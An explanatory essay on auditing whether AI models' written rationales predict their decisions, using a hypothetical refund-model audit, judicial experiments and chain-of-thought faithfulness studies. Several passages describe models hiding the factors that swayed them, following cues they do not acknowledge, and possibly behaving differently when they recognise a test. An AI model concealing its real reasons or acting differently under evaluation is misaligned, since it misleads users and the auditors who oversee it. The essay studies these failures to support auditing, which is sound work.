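Step-by-step reasoning is not always the better guide, since Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' final explanations were more useful than the reasoning they wrote before answering. But that reasoning averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations and only about 33 for the step-by-step rationales in Hong and Roth's study, and the useful steps may be hard to find in a long transcript.

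Tools that read a model's internal activity have not solved the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an observer, Claude Opus 4.8, three such tools to help it predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. It predicted no better with any of them than it did by reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually described the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. One tool's outputs included the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where it existed. A rationale at least connects a feature to a behaviour, and an observer needs that connection to make a prediction.

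### A worked audit of 200 refund requests

In a hypothetical audit of the shop's refund model, the auditor pairs earlier decisions with 200 logged requests that differ in one or two facts. An observer predicts the model's decision on each new request, first without the rationale for the earlier decision and then with it. These are the results:

| | Right with the rationale | Wrong with the rationale | Total |
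|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the rationale | 140 | 10 | 150 |
| Wrong without the rationale | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 165 | 35 | 200 |

Accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, a gain of 7.5 points, and

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{0.825 - 0.75}{1 - 0.75} = 0.30.$$

The rationale corrected 25 predictions and spoiled 10. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor can use *McNemar's test*, which ignores the 165 requests where the rationale made no difference to whether the prediction was right. If rationales were useless, each of the other 35 would be as likely to be a correction as a spoiled prediction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10, in either direction, is then

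$$2 \times \frac{1}{2^{35}}\sum_{k=25}^{35}\binom{35}{k} \approx 0.017.$$

The benefit is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is much less certain. A 95% confidence interval for NSG runs from about 0.08 to 0.47.

The separate counts are worth reporting because NSG depends only on their difference. A rationale that corrected 45 predictions and spoiled 30 would also have an NSG of 0.30, but a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in ten. It would also mislead three times as many readers who had predicted correctly. In Hong and Roth's comparison, rationales written after the answer produced a real gain for one model, correcting 90 predictions about it, but they also spoiled 51.

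McNemar's test assumes that the 200 requests are independent. If several of them test the same rationale, the true uncertainty is greater than the test indicates, as it was with variants of the same forum post. Some of the 35 changes may also be due to randomness in the observer's predictions. Asking the observer for predictions twice without the rationale shows how many changes to expect from randomness alone.

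The auditor next runs each new request twenty times to find the ceiling. Suppose the model always decides 160 of them the same way and decides the other 40 one way in three-quarters of the runs. The best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{160 + 0.75 \times 40}{200} = 0.95,$$

and the highest attainable NSG is

$$\frac{0.95 - 0.75}{1 - 0.75} = 0.80.$$

The rationales accounted for 0.30 of this 0.80. A perfect observer could expect to get 190 predictions right, 40 more than the baseline, and the rationales accounted for 15 of those 40.

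An audit of this size can't show whether the shop's model has any special knowledge of itself. In Mayne and colleagues' data, a model's own explanations scored about three NSG points higher than another model's. With 50 baseline mistakes, three points is one and a half predictions, so detecting the difference would take thousands of requests. Only the divergent cases, not an NSG of 0.30, can show whether the rationale overrides the model's default when the two conflict.

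### Worst cases and models with a motive to mislead

The ten spoiled predictions may matter more than the other 190. If they are scattered at random, a few customers will be surprised. If they all concern customers who complained about the shop before, the rationales leave out something about how the model treats such people, and an NSG of 0.30 doesn't show it. The score for one group of cases can be far from the average, as with the Gemma model that scored 34% overall and −30% on moral dilemmas. The auditor should read every spoiled prediction and look for what they have in common.

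An audit can miss rare failures. If a rationale is badly misleading in one request in 1,000, an audit of 200 random requests has an 82% chance of missing the problem. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 3,000 requests. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that NSG is an average and may give too little assurance where a single failure could be disastrous.

Mayne and colleagues also measured NSG where models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. A model that wanted to conceal a preference would do best to explain itself accurately nearly all the time, which would give it a high NSG, and to mislead only when the preference was at stake. It could also behave differently when it recognised a test. The researchers searched more than 145,000 explanations for signs of this and found six in which a model seemed clearly aware of an artificial setting. In four of them,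 Gemini 3 Pro had recognised the public diabetes dataset. This is only partly reassuring, because the search can't find a model that notices the test and doesn't mention it. Drawing more cases at random is an inefficient way to catch such a model, so the auditor has to guess what it might be concealing and build cases in which that factor would change the decision.

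## Testing for a factor that the rationale leaves out

Suppose most of the ten spoiled predictions in the refund audit do concern customers who had complained about the shop before. The complaints may be influencing the model, but customers who complain may also report faults later or own more expensive lamps, and logged requests can't separate these explanations. The auditor has to build requests that differ only in whether the customer had complained before.

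A *factorial experiment* varies two or more factors independently, so that every combination occurs. Here one factor is the lateness that the rationales cite, and the other is the complaint that the model should ignore. The auditor writes four versions of each request and runs each version many times. Suppose the model refuses a refund at these rates:

| | Complained before | Never complained |
|---|---|---|
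| Reported late | 96% | 90% |
| Reported on time | 38% | 10% |

Let $p_{lc}$ be the refusal rate, with $l = 1$ for a late report and $c = 1$ for a previous complaint. The average effect of each factor is

$$\text{lateness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{11} - p_{01}) + (p_{10} - p_{00})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.58 + 0.80) = 0.69,$$

$$\text{complaint} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{11} - p_{10}) + (p_{01} - p_{00})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.06 + 0.28) = 0.17.$$

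The auditor then counts how often the written reasons mention each factor. If nearly all the late refusals cite lateness and none of the refusals cites a complaint, the rationales are right about lateness but omit a factor that raises the refusal rate by an average of 17 percentage points. The two factors also *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. A complaint raises the refusal rate by only 6 points for late requests, but by 28 points for requests made on time.

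To find out whether the cited reason matters, an experimenter has to vary it as well as the complaint. Holste and Spamann (2025) explain why in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*. If irrelevant factors account for only a small part of judges' decisions, the large unexplained remainder could be due to the law or to other irrelevant factors that nobody tested.

### Federal judges and two generals

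The best-known experiment of this kind on real judges is Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016). They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant, the most senior general of a state neighbouring Bosnia, had supplied ammunition, fuel and officers' salaries to an armed group in Bosnia that he knew was committing war crimes. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting those crimes. The only question on appeal was whether the law required his help to be "specifically directed" at the crimes. The prosecution conceded that his help was not specifically directed at them, so the judges had to acquit him if the law required it to be.

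Half the judges received an earlier appeal decision that rejected this requirement, and the other half received one that stated it. Both precedents were weak. For example, the decision that stated the requirement did so only in passing, while defining a different kind of liability.

Spamann and Klöhn also varied which general was the defendant. Ante Horvat, a Croat, expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, told the trial court that his "only regret about the war" was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Law professors who read a description of the experiment predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant would.

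The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges affirmed the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two generals. In the table of decisions in the study's *Online Appendix*, 7 of 17 judges affirmed Horvat's conviction and 13 of 15 affirmed Vuković's. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, the statute and sometimes policy. Spamann and Klöhn report that none mentioned the defendant's characteristics, which is true with one exception. A judge who affirmed Horvat's conviction mentioned his remorse, writing that Horvat had failed to restrain the killers at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over".

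The judges' reasons also suggest how an unmentioned factor could affect a decision. Eleven judges discussed the precedent that rejected the requirement. All five who had Vuković as the defendant followed it, but only three of the six who had Horvat did. The other three gave respectable legal grounds for not following it, such as that the defendant in the earlier case had been present at the scene. An unsympathetic defendant may have made the precedent look more persuasive. If so, each judge could have been sincere about the law and still have left out the factor that changed the decision.

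With only 32 judges, the 95% confidence interval for the 45-point gap runs from about 12 to 67 points. Three judges had also entered a reversal although their reasons argued for affirming, and the gap is about 37 points in the corrected data that later papers use. Each judge saw only one version, so the experiment can't show that the general's character changed any particular judge's decision. It also can't show what about him mattered, because the two men differed in nationality and politics as well as remorse.

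In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) raise the legal objection that a judge could take remorse as a sign that the defendant lacked the guilty mind the crime requires. The argument is weak in this case because the parties had agreed that the defendant knew about the crimes. No judge made this argument. If some judges relied on it without saying so, their written reasons were still incomplete.

Later experiments had mixed results. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected their decisions and at best weak evidence that the law did. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, used the war-crimes appeal again, with 299 judges from seven countries. They could barely detect an effect of precedent, and estimated that it was smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the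 defendant. The effect of an irrelevant factor evidently depends on the case, so the 45 points should not be taken as a general measure of judicial bias.

Written reasons can also omit a legitimate factor. China's Supreme People's Court forbids judges to cite most earlier decisions as the basis of a judgment. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, gave the war-crimes appeal to 48 Chinese judges. Of the judges given a precedent strongly favouring the defendant, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those given one of two weaker precedents. Only 29% of the judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons. The others probably left it out because of a convention about what a judgment may contain, and a language model could learn such conventions from the judgments in its training data.

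### The same appeal before language models

Posner and Saran repeated the American experiment with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. They ran each of the four versions with 25 *seeds*, numbers that are meant to fix a model's random choices. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from summaries of them, but it received the briefs and the agreed facts in full. Posner and Saran compared its decisions with those of the judges and of 91 American law students whom Spamann and Klöhn had tested separately. Each group affirmed the conviction at roughly these rates:

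| Precedent and defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours affirming, sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Favours affirming, unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Favours reversing, sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Favours reversing, unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o affirmed 22 points less often when the precedent favoured reversal, which is a clear effect. It affirmed 6 points less often for the unsympathetic defendant, but this difference is the opposite of what bias would predict and could easily be chance. The students behaved similarly. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) concludes that they cannot, because the students and the judges gave opposite results.

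In the judges' column, judges with the sympathetic defendant affirmed about twice as often when the precedent called for reversal, a result that also fits no theory's predictions. The two groups compared had about ten and six judges.

GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its opinions, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. But it affirmed about three-quarters of the time even when the precedent favoured reversal, so it often cited a precedent without following it. In another run, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too. The effect of precedent on its decisions disappeared, yet 89% of its opinions still cited precedent. An auditor therefore can't measure a reason's influence by how often the model cites it.

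The role in the prompt also mattered. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to act as a legal scholar and assess the trial court's ruling, it agreed with the conviction significantly more often for the *sympathetic* defendant, and still never mentioned sympathy. An audit should use the deployed system's prompt, because a factor can affect decisions under one prompt but not another.

Posner and Saran also tested six newer models, each at two settings of randomness. Four of the six could read all the materials in full:

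| Model | Effect of precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes, at both settings | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, at both settings | Reversed at one setting, none at the other |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes, at both settings | Yes, at both settings |
| GPT-4.1 | Reversed at one setting, yes at the other | None at one setting, yes at the other |

The other two, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked from summaries and showed an effect of precedent but not of sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the subtle signs of the defendant's character. But by their own description, those signs appeared only in the briefs and the agreed facts, which every model received in full. It seems more likely that the models differ, or that a longer text changes how they respond to the same facts.

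When sympathy did affect the newer models, the precedent usually favoured reversal. When the precedent favoured affirming, they affirmed almost every time, whoever the defendant was. Posner and Saran think the models lean towards affirming because appeal courts usually affirm, and that a precedent for reversal counteracts this tendency, which allows sympathy to influence the decision.

Arithmetic alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose sympathy halves the odds that a model affirms. If the model would otherwise affirm 98% of the time, the rate falls to 96%, a drop that 25 runs would almost never reveal. If it would otherwise affirm 60% of the time, the rate falls to 43%. Auditors should therefore test for an unstated factor in cases where the stated factors leave the outcome uncertain. In half the experiment, GPT-4o affirmed 49 times out of 50, so that half could hardly have revealed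 leniency towards Horvat.

### Whether repeated runs are a sample

Judges differ in experience and temperament, so a sample of them supports conclusions about other judges, at least ones like those who volunteered. Twenty-five runs of GPT-4o differ only by chance, which is why Posner and Saran interpret their significance tests as describing the stability of a single model, not a population of independent deciders. When they later repeated the experiment with the same 100 combinations of seed and version, 24 of the outcomes changed, so fixing the seed did not make the results fully reproducible.

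This matters less for an audit than it may seem. If the shop uses one model for every request, the audit doesn't need to generalise to other models, and repeated runs are the right way to estimate how often that model refuses. But all the judges and all the runs decided the same appeal, and repeated runs can't show whether a different appeal would have given a different result. Posner and Saran later gave several models the car accident case, and most were again influenced by the law and not by sympathy.

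Suppose an auditor tests a factor in $C$ cases, with $r$ runs of each case with the factor and $r$ without it. If the model refuses at a rate of about $p$ and the factor's true effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the standard error of the estimated average effect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{C} + \frac{2p(1-p)}{C\,r}}.$$

More runs per case shrink only the second term. With $p = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.15$ and 400 runs in total, the standard error is 16 points if the auditor uses all the runs on one case, and even a million runs would only reduce it to 15. If the auditor instead spreads the 400 runs over 50 cases, with four runs of each version per case, the standard error is 5 points.

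Extra runs of a single case can also make a trivial effect statistically significant, since an auditor can collect as many as they want. The size of the effect therefore deserves more attention than its p-value.

### Hidden cues

Researchers who study *chain-of-thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, use a simpler version of the same method. They ask a question, ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, and check whether the model switches to that answer and whether its reasoning cites the cue as the reason. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, using cues such as a remark in which the user suggested an answer. Models followed the cues, but their reasoning almost never mentioned them. In 2025 Anthropic researchers applied the test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When a cue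 had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Averaged over six kinds of cue, the cues moved between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model. The models' reasoning acknowledged the cue in 40% to 90% of those cases. These are the results for the five cues that consisted of added text:

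| Cue | Answers changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data fields give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from a stolen key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Of the five cues, the one about the model's own earlier answer changed the fewest answers, about 11% of those it could have changed. Models also acknowledged it least often. A model may therefore favor consistency with its earlier answers without acknowledging it.

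Most people who use a model see only its final answer. A rough keyword search found the cue mentioned in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. An auditor who reads the hidden reasoning could therefore conclude that a model is candid even when the answer its customers see doesn't mention the cue.

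These percentages depend heavily on the method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, probably in part because Young's cues were more explicit. The rate also depends on how the reasoning is judged. For the professor cue, an automated method that required the reasoning to depend on the professor's opinion counted 53.9% of cases as acknowledged, while one that accepted any mention of the professor counted 97.3%.

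A model may also switch to the suggested answer by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model normally answers correctly and cues that suggest a wrong answer. A model is unlikely to give a particular wrong answer by chance when it has no list to choose from.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming a cue that influenced it. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to look harder for arguments on that side, and those arguments might then actually produce its answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers a similar possibility, that a cue adds a slight bias that accumulates through the reasoning, mostly without being mentioned. To find where a cue has its effect, the researchers restart the model from different points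 in its reasoning and see how the answers change.

This is a reasonable defence of the reasoning as a record of steps, but it is less useful for predicting the next decision. If a refund depends partly on whether the customer has complained before, an observer who knows only the model's stated arguments will mispredict the next complainer's case, even if the model did rely on those arguments.

A different objection is that the test will stop working as models improve. The acknowledgment rate is

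$$\frac{\text{answers the cue changed and the reasoning acknowledged}}{\text{answers the cue changed}},$$

so a model that ignores every cue has no rate at all. Suppose a model acknowledges the cue in 70% of the cases where it matters. If cues change 400 of 1,000 answers, the auditor can estimate that rate to within about 5 points. If they change only 10, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. The ten would also be unusual cases, probably ones where the model had no firm view, and might not represent how it explains its other decisions.

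The objection is sound in principle, but published results don't yet show that cues are losing their effect. In Young's study, every model followed at least a fifth of the cues. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions, and cues towards a wrong answer changed between 72% and 82% of their answers. Claude acknowledged such cues about half the time, and the other two almost never did. If models learn to resist cues involving professors and stolen answer keys, the sensible response is to test subtler factors that occur in real cases, such as whether a shop's customer has complained before.

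### Choosing which factors to vary

An auditor can't test every combination of factors, because a full factorial experiment with $k$ factors that are each present or absent needs $2^k$ versions of every case, or 1,024 for ten factors. A design that needs fewer runs sets each factor at random in every case. The auditor then estimates each factor's average effect by comparing all the cases that have it with all those that lack it, so the same runs can be used for every factor. But with this design the auditor may miss interactions, such as a complaint that matters only when the report is on time.

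The spoiled predictions will suggest some factors to test, and others come from outside the data. The law forbids basing decisions on some factors, such as sex or race in many settings, and the shop's own rules may forbid more. The auditor should also ask which factors the shop or the model's developer would gain from using. If refusing refunds to customers who rarely buy anything would save money, the auditor should test for past spending even if nothing in the logs points to it.

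*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a system that automates part of the search. It proposes factors that might sway a model in hiring, lending or university admissions, tests each one, and discards any that the model mentions in its reasoning, leaving only influences that the model does not disclose. Testing many factors makes false alarms more likely. With 20 irrelevant factors and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to matter. The system therefore uses a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 factors, the threshold would be 0.25%, which makes small real effects harder to detect.

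How a model learns of a factor can matter as much as which factor it is. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, gave 14 models everyday moral dilemmas in which one person's sex and race were either stated or had to be inferred from a logic puzzle. When models had to infer them, decisions against the person rose by 4.4 percentage points on average, while decisions in the person's favour hardly changed. The increase remained when the researchers counted only correctly solved puzzles. Three models, including GPT-4o, moved in the opposite direction. Shafiei and colleagues think that models act more fairly when they see an explicit label because it resembles a fairness test, although solving a puzzle may also affect their judgment. Customers seldom state their race, but a name or an address may suggest it, so the auditor should vary those as well as the label.

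A null result is also harder to interpret if the auditor varies several facts together. The null result for the two generals might mean that neither nationality nor remorse affected GPT-4o's decisions, or that their effects cancelled out. Varying the two facts separately would distinguish these explanations.

Suppose the shop's auditor uses 400 runs to test 50 on-time requests, with and without a note of an earlier complaint, and the refusal rate is the same in both versions. With a standard error of about 5 points, the true average effect of the note could still be about 11 points in either direction. The auditor can report that limit for complaints recorded in the account notes. The test doesn't show whether the model treats customers differently because of their postcode, or because an angry message implies a complaint that no note records.

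## Judging a departure from the rationale

Suppose the shop's model grants a refund to a customer who reported a cracked lamp 50 days after delivery, although it refused an earlier customer "because the fault was reported late". This is a departure, a later decision that differs from what the rationale predicts, and it has at least five possible explanations. The two customers' cases may differ in a way that justifies different decisions. The model's rule may have changed since the refusal. The wording of the request, or the order of the facts in it, may have changed the decision. The grant may be a random result that the model would rarely repeat. Or lateness may never have influenced the model's decisions. An auditor can usually find out which explanation is right by running more cases, but not by comparing these two decisions alone.

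### Repeating both cases

The easiest test is to run the new request again, perhaps twenty times. If the model grants it in 19 runs, the departure is stable and needs an explanation. If the model grants it in about half, the request is a close call. If the model grants it in only one or two, it normally follows its rationale and the logged grant was a fluke. Departures found by searching a log are especially likely to be flukes. A model that refuses each of 1,000 late requests with a probability of 97% will grant about 30 of them, even if its rule has no exceptions.

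The auditor should also rerun the original refusal. If the model now usually grants that request, either its rule has changed or the original refusal was the fluke. A lasting change usually comes from new instructions or a new version of the model. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and later GPT-5.6 Sol about 50 clinical dilemmas, ten times each. Every dilemma offered two medically reasonable recommendations, and the two versions usually chose different ones on six of the dilemmas. Some of the six may have been close calls, since GPT-5.2 gave near-unanimous answers on only 80% of the cases.

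### Rewording the case

A stable departure may still depend on how someone wrote the request. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B decided who was at fault, and then judged edited versions of the posts. For a small sample, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the post:

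| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail altered or added, or one sentence removed | 7.5% |
| A remark that favours or criticises the narrator | 10.8% |
| The same events told from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the 7.5% to chance, because the models gave differing verdicts on 8.3% of unedited posts when asked three times. That comparison is too generous. If a model gives the less common of two verdicts with probability $p$, three runs disagree with probability

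$$1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3 = 3p(1-p),$$

but a single run differs from the usual verdict with probability only $p$, which is between a third and two-thirds as much. The fair benchmark is therefore roughly 3% to 6%, and trivial edits probably had a small real effect.

The larger effects are harder to interpret. In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. A human reader might do the same, since the remark is evidence of his attitude. The 55% is partly a measurement problem, because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice. Extended reasoning did not clearly help, since four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts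 when the instructions changed.

Newer models did better on the clinical dilemmas. Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the ethically important phrases at five levels, up to a complete change of words, and tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At every level, fewer than 9% of answers departed from the model's usual one, compared with 3% when the wording stayed the same. They also reversed the meaning of the phrases, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other, and far more answers changed. An auditor should copy this control, because a model that ignored the facts would also pass a rewording test.

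In the lamp example, the auditor might shorten the customer's message, correct its spelling and replace "cracked" with "broken". These edits should not change any information relevant to a refund. Changing "I found the crack yesterday" to "there is a crack" would break this rule, because it leaves out when the customer found the crack.

### Reordering the case

Changing the order of two options is a cleaner test than changing the wording, because it changes no facts. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. A model that ranks the principles must choose *transitively*. If it treats cruelty as worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty as worse than disrespect, it must treat cruelty as worse than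 disrespect.

The researchers paired seven principles in all 21 possible ways. They built six sets of these pairs, from the most severe wrongs to the least, and presented every pair in both orders. For each model and level of severity, they compared the two resulting rankings or, where the choices formed no ranking, the violations of transitivity. Reversing the order changed the result in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent model, with the same result in three of its six comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, reversing the order moved physical harm from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

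This doesn't mean that the models reversed 87% of their choices. One changed choice out of 21 is enough to change a ranking. If reversing the order altered each choice independently with a probability of only 9%, it would change

$$1 - 0.91^{21} \approx 86\%$$

of the rankings. The models also had no opportunity to reason, because Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read the probabilities that each model assigned to "1" and "2" as its first word. People show order effects in moral judgment too, as the study acknowledges.

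When the study's researchers averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual rankings. An auditor who averages over both orders before looking for departures may therefore find a rule that the model follows in no actual presentation.

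A model can pass the reordering test and still be easily swayed by the user's framing. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training a model on moral arguments reduced the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the options from 14.3% to 6.6%, but raised the model's acceptance of the user's framing from 5.2% to 7.5%. Showing the untrained model four chosen examples instead reduced order effects to 2.1% but raised acceptance of the framing to 29.0%. The auditor therefore needs to test for acceptance of the user's framing as well as for order effects.

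### A contradiction rate of 78%

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report contradiction rates of up to 78% when a model answers within a single school of ethics. For each of four scenarios, they wrote three prompts in the style of each of three schools: deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules; utilitarianism, which judges them by their outcomes; and virtue ethics, which looks at the agent's character. Three small open-weight models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered all 36 prompts.

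Human annotators and agents built on Google's Gemini translated the answers into modal logic, which adds symbols to ordinary logic for what must be true ($\Box$), what may be true ($\Diamond$) and what someone ought to do ($\bigcirc$). The researchers then compared, two at a time, the three answers to each set of prompts and looked for conflicting statements.

The 78% is seven of the nine pairs in one scenario under deontology. Across the whole study, the cells of the results tables imply conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%. The overall averages printed for utilitarianism and virtue ethics are higher than their cells imply. Each model apparently answered each prompt once, so nobody knows how many conflicts repeating the same prompt would have produced.

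The prompts in that scenario are not equivalent either. A woman with dementia asks every morning where her husband is, and her child tells her he is at the shop, although he died five years ago. One prompt describes the lie as violating a universal duty to tell the truth and asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her, and asks the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, so a consistent model could well answer no to one and yes to the other. The prompts also argue for opposite sides. A model that favours whichever duty the prompt emphasises has a fault, but it is closer to suggestibility than to an inability to apply a rule.

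The translation creates some conflicts of its own. In one answer, Llama wrote that the moral correctness of the choice depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it wrote that this depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on considering long-term effects. With $M$ for the choice's correctness, $B$ for a basis in motivations and consequences, $W$ for the weighing and $E$ for the long-term effects, the translations are

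$$M \leftrightarrow B \quad \text{and} \quad M \leftrightarrow \bigcirc(W \wedge E).$$

Together, the two formulas imply $B \leftrightarrow \bigcirc(W \wedge E)$, and Nokhiz and colleagues object that this equates a description with an obligation. But both formulas can be true at once, and "depends on" does not mean "is equivalent to". An ordinary reader would see two vague answers that roughly agree.

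Formal translation is still reasonable because it makes an auditor specify exactly which statements conflict. It works best on definite commitments, such as "refuse every late request" and "grant this late request", which need little interpretation.

### What the law accepts as a distinction

If a departure persists through repetition, rewording and reordering, the auditor should ask the model what distinguishes the two cases. As with the original rationale, it's best to ask in a new message after the decision. The question should leave room for the answer that nothing distinguishes them. Even so, a language model will nearly always name some difference, and the law's rules help to separate good distinctions from bad ones.

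A court that distinguishes a precedent must add to the old ruling's conditions and preserve its result on the old facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the court also may not rely on a fact that was present in the earlier case, because the earlier court decided as it did despite that fact. Relying on it would imply that the precedent was wrong, and only a court with the power to overrule may act on that view.

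Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives the example of an airline that refuses to carry a pet crocodile, even though it is leashed or caged. A court holds that this was not discrimination, because the animal was a safety or hygiene risk. If another passenger then brings a leashed assistance dog that also poses a risk, the court may not use the leash as its reason to rule for that passenger, but it may use the fact that the dog is an assistance animal.

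A new fact can justify a departure only if it weakens the case for the side that would win under the precedent. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) makes this an explicit premise. An opponent can reply that another difference between the cases cancels the new fact's effect. For example, if the shop's helpline told a customer to wait before reporting a crack, that favours her, but an email the next day telling her to report it at once may cancel the advantage.

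Lawyers also escape precedents by pointing to a fact missing from the new case. The shop's model might grant a late refund on an unopened lamp and explain that its earlier refusal had depended on the package being opened. Mullins calls this *restrictive reinterpretation* and argues that it is a limited form of overruling, because it turns a fact that the first decision did not rely on into a necessary condition. *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* would accept it as a distinction. Mullins's classification suits an audit better, because he shows that unlimited reinterpretation makes the stated reason worthless. If a decider may always add the other facts that favoured the winner to its old reason, the reason model requires no more than the result model, which ignores reasons.

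### The worry that a clever decider can always find a difference

No two cases are identical, so a decider who dislikes a precedent can always find some difference. Llewellyn (1930), in *The Bramble Bush*, told law students that courts have two contradictory doctrines of precedent, both respectable. Courts read welcome precedents loosely, treating every broad statement as binding, and read unwelcome ones strictly, limiting them to their facts. At the extreme, the strict reading leaves a rule that "holds only of redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars", and the court has overruled the precedent without admitting it. *What About the Precedent* (2021) suggests that judges who disagree with a precedent may find it easier to claim that the facts differ than to challenge its reasoning.

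The formal limits don't prevent this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts don't presume against distinguishing, and they needn't ask what the earlier court would have done with the new facts. On its account, the difference between the cases must justify departing from the precedent better than the old facts did. If a precedent concerned jewellery and the new case concerns land, the court must follow the precedent unless land raises some special consideration. This test requires people to compare the strength of reasons, and some legal theorists doubt that they generally can.

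A distinction is itself a rationale, so an auditor can also test what it predicts on fresh cases. Some should be otherwise unappealing requests that include the new fact, and others should be appealing requests that lack it. If the model relies on the difference only when it leads to a result the model would have reached anyway, the difference doesn't explain the model's decisions.

### One honest distinction and one evasive one

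In the first case, a customer reported her cracked lamp late because the shop's helpline had told her to wait. The model grants her refund in 19 of 20 runs, regardless of how the auditor words or orders the request, and still refuses the original customer. When asked how the two cases differ, it cites the helpline's advice, a reason that meets the formal limits.

The auditor writes 40 new late requests with different products and customers, all including the bad advice. Half of these customers have complained before, which tends to count against them with this model. The model grants 36 of the 40, including 17 of the 20 from people who had complained. It grants three when the auditor removes the advice, and six when the auditor restores the advice but adds that the helpline corrected it the next day. The distinction is honest, because it predicts refusals as well as grants and holds for customers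 whom the model usually treats worse.

Suppose another customer writes a long, warm message about a lamp she bought for her father's birthday. She too reported the crack late and opened the package, but the model grants her refund in 18 of 20 runs. The stated reason is that the lamp was a gift. It satisfies every formal limit and sounds fair, since a gift may sit in a cupboard until the birthday.

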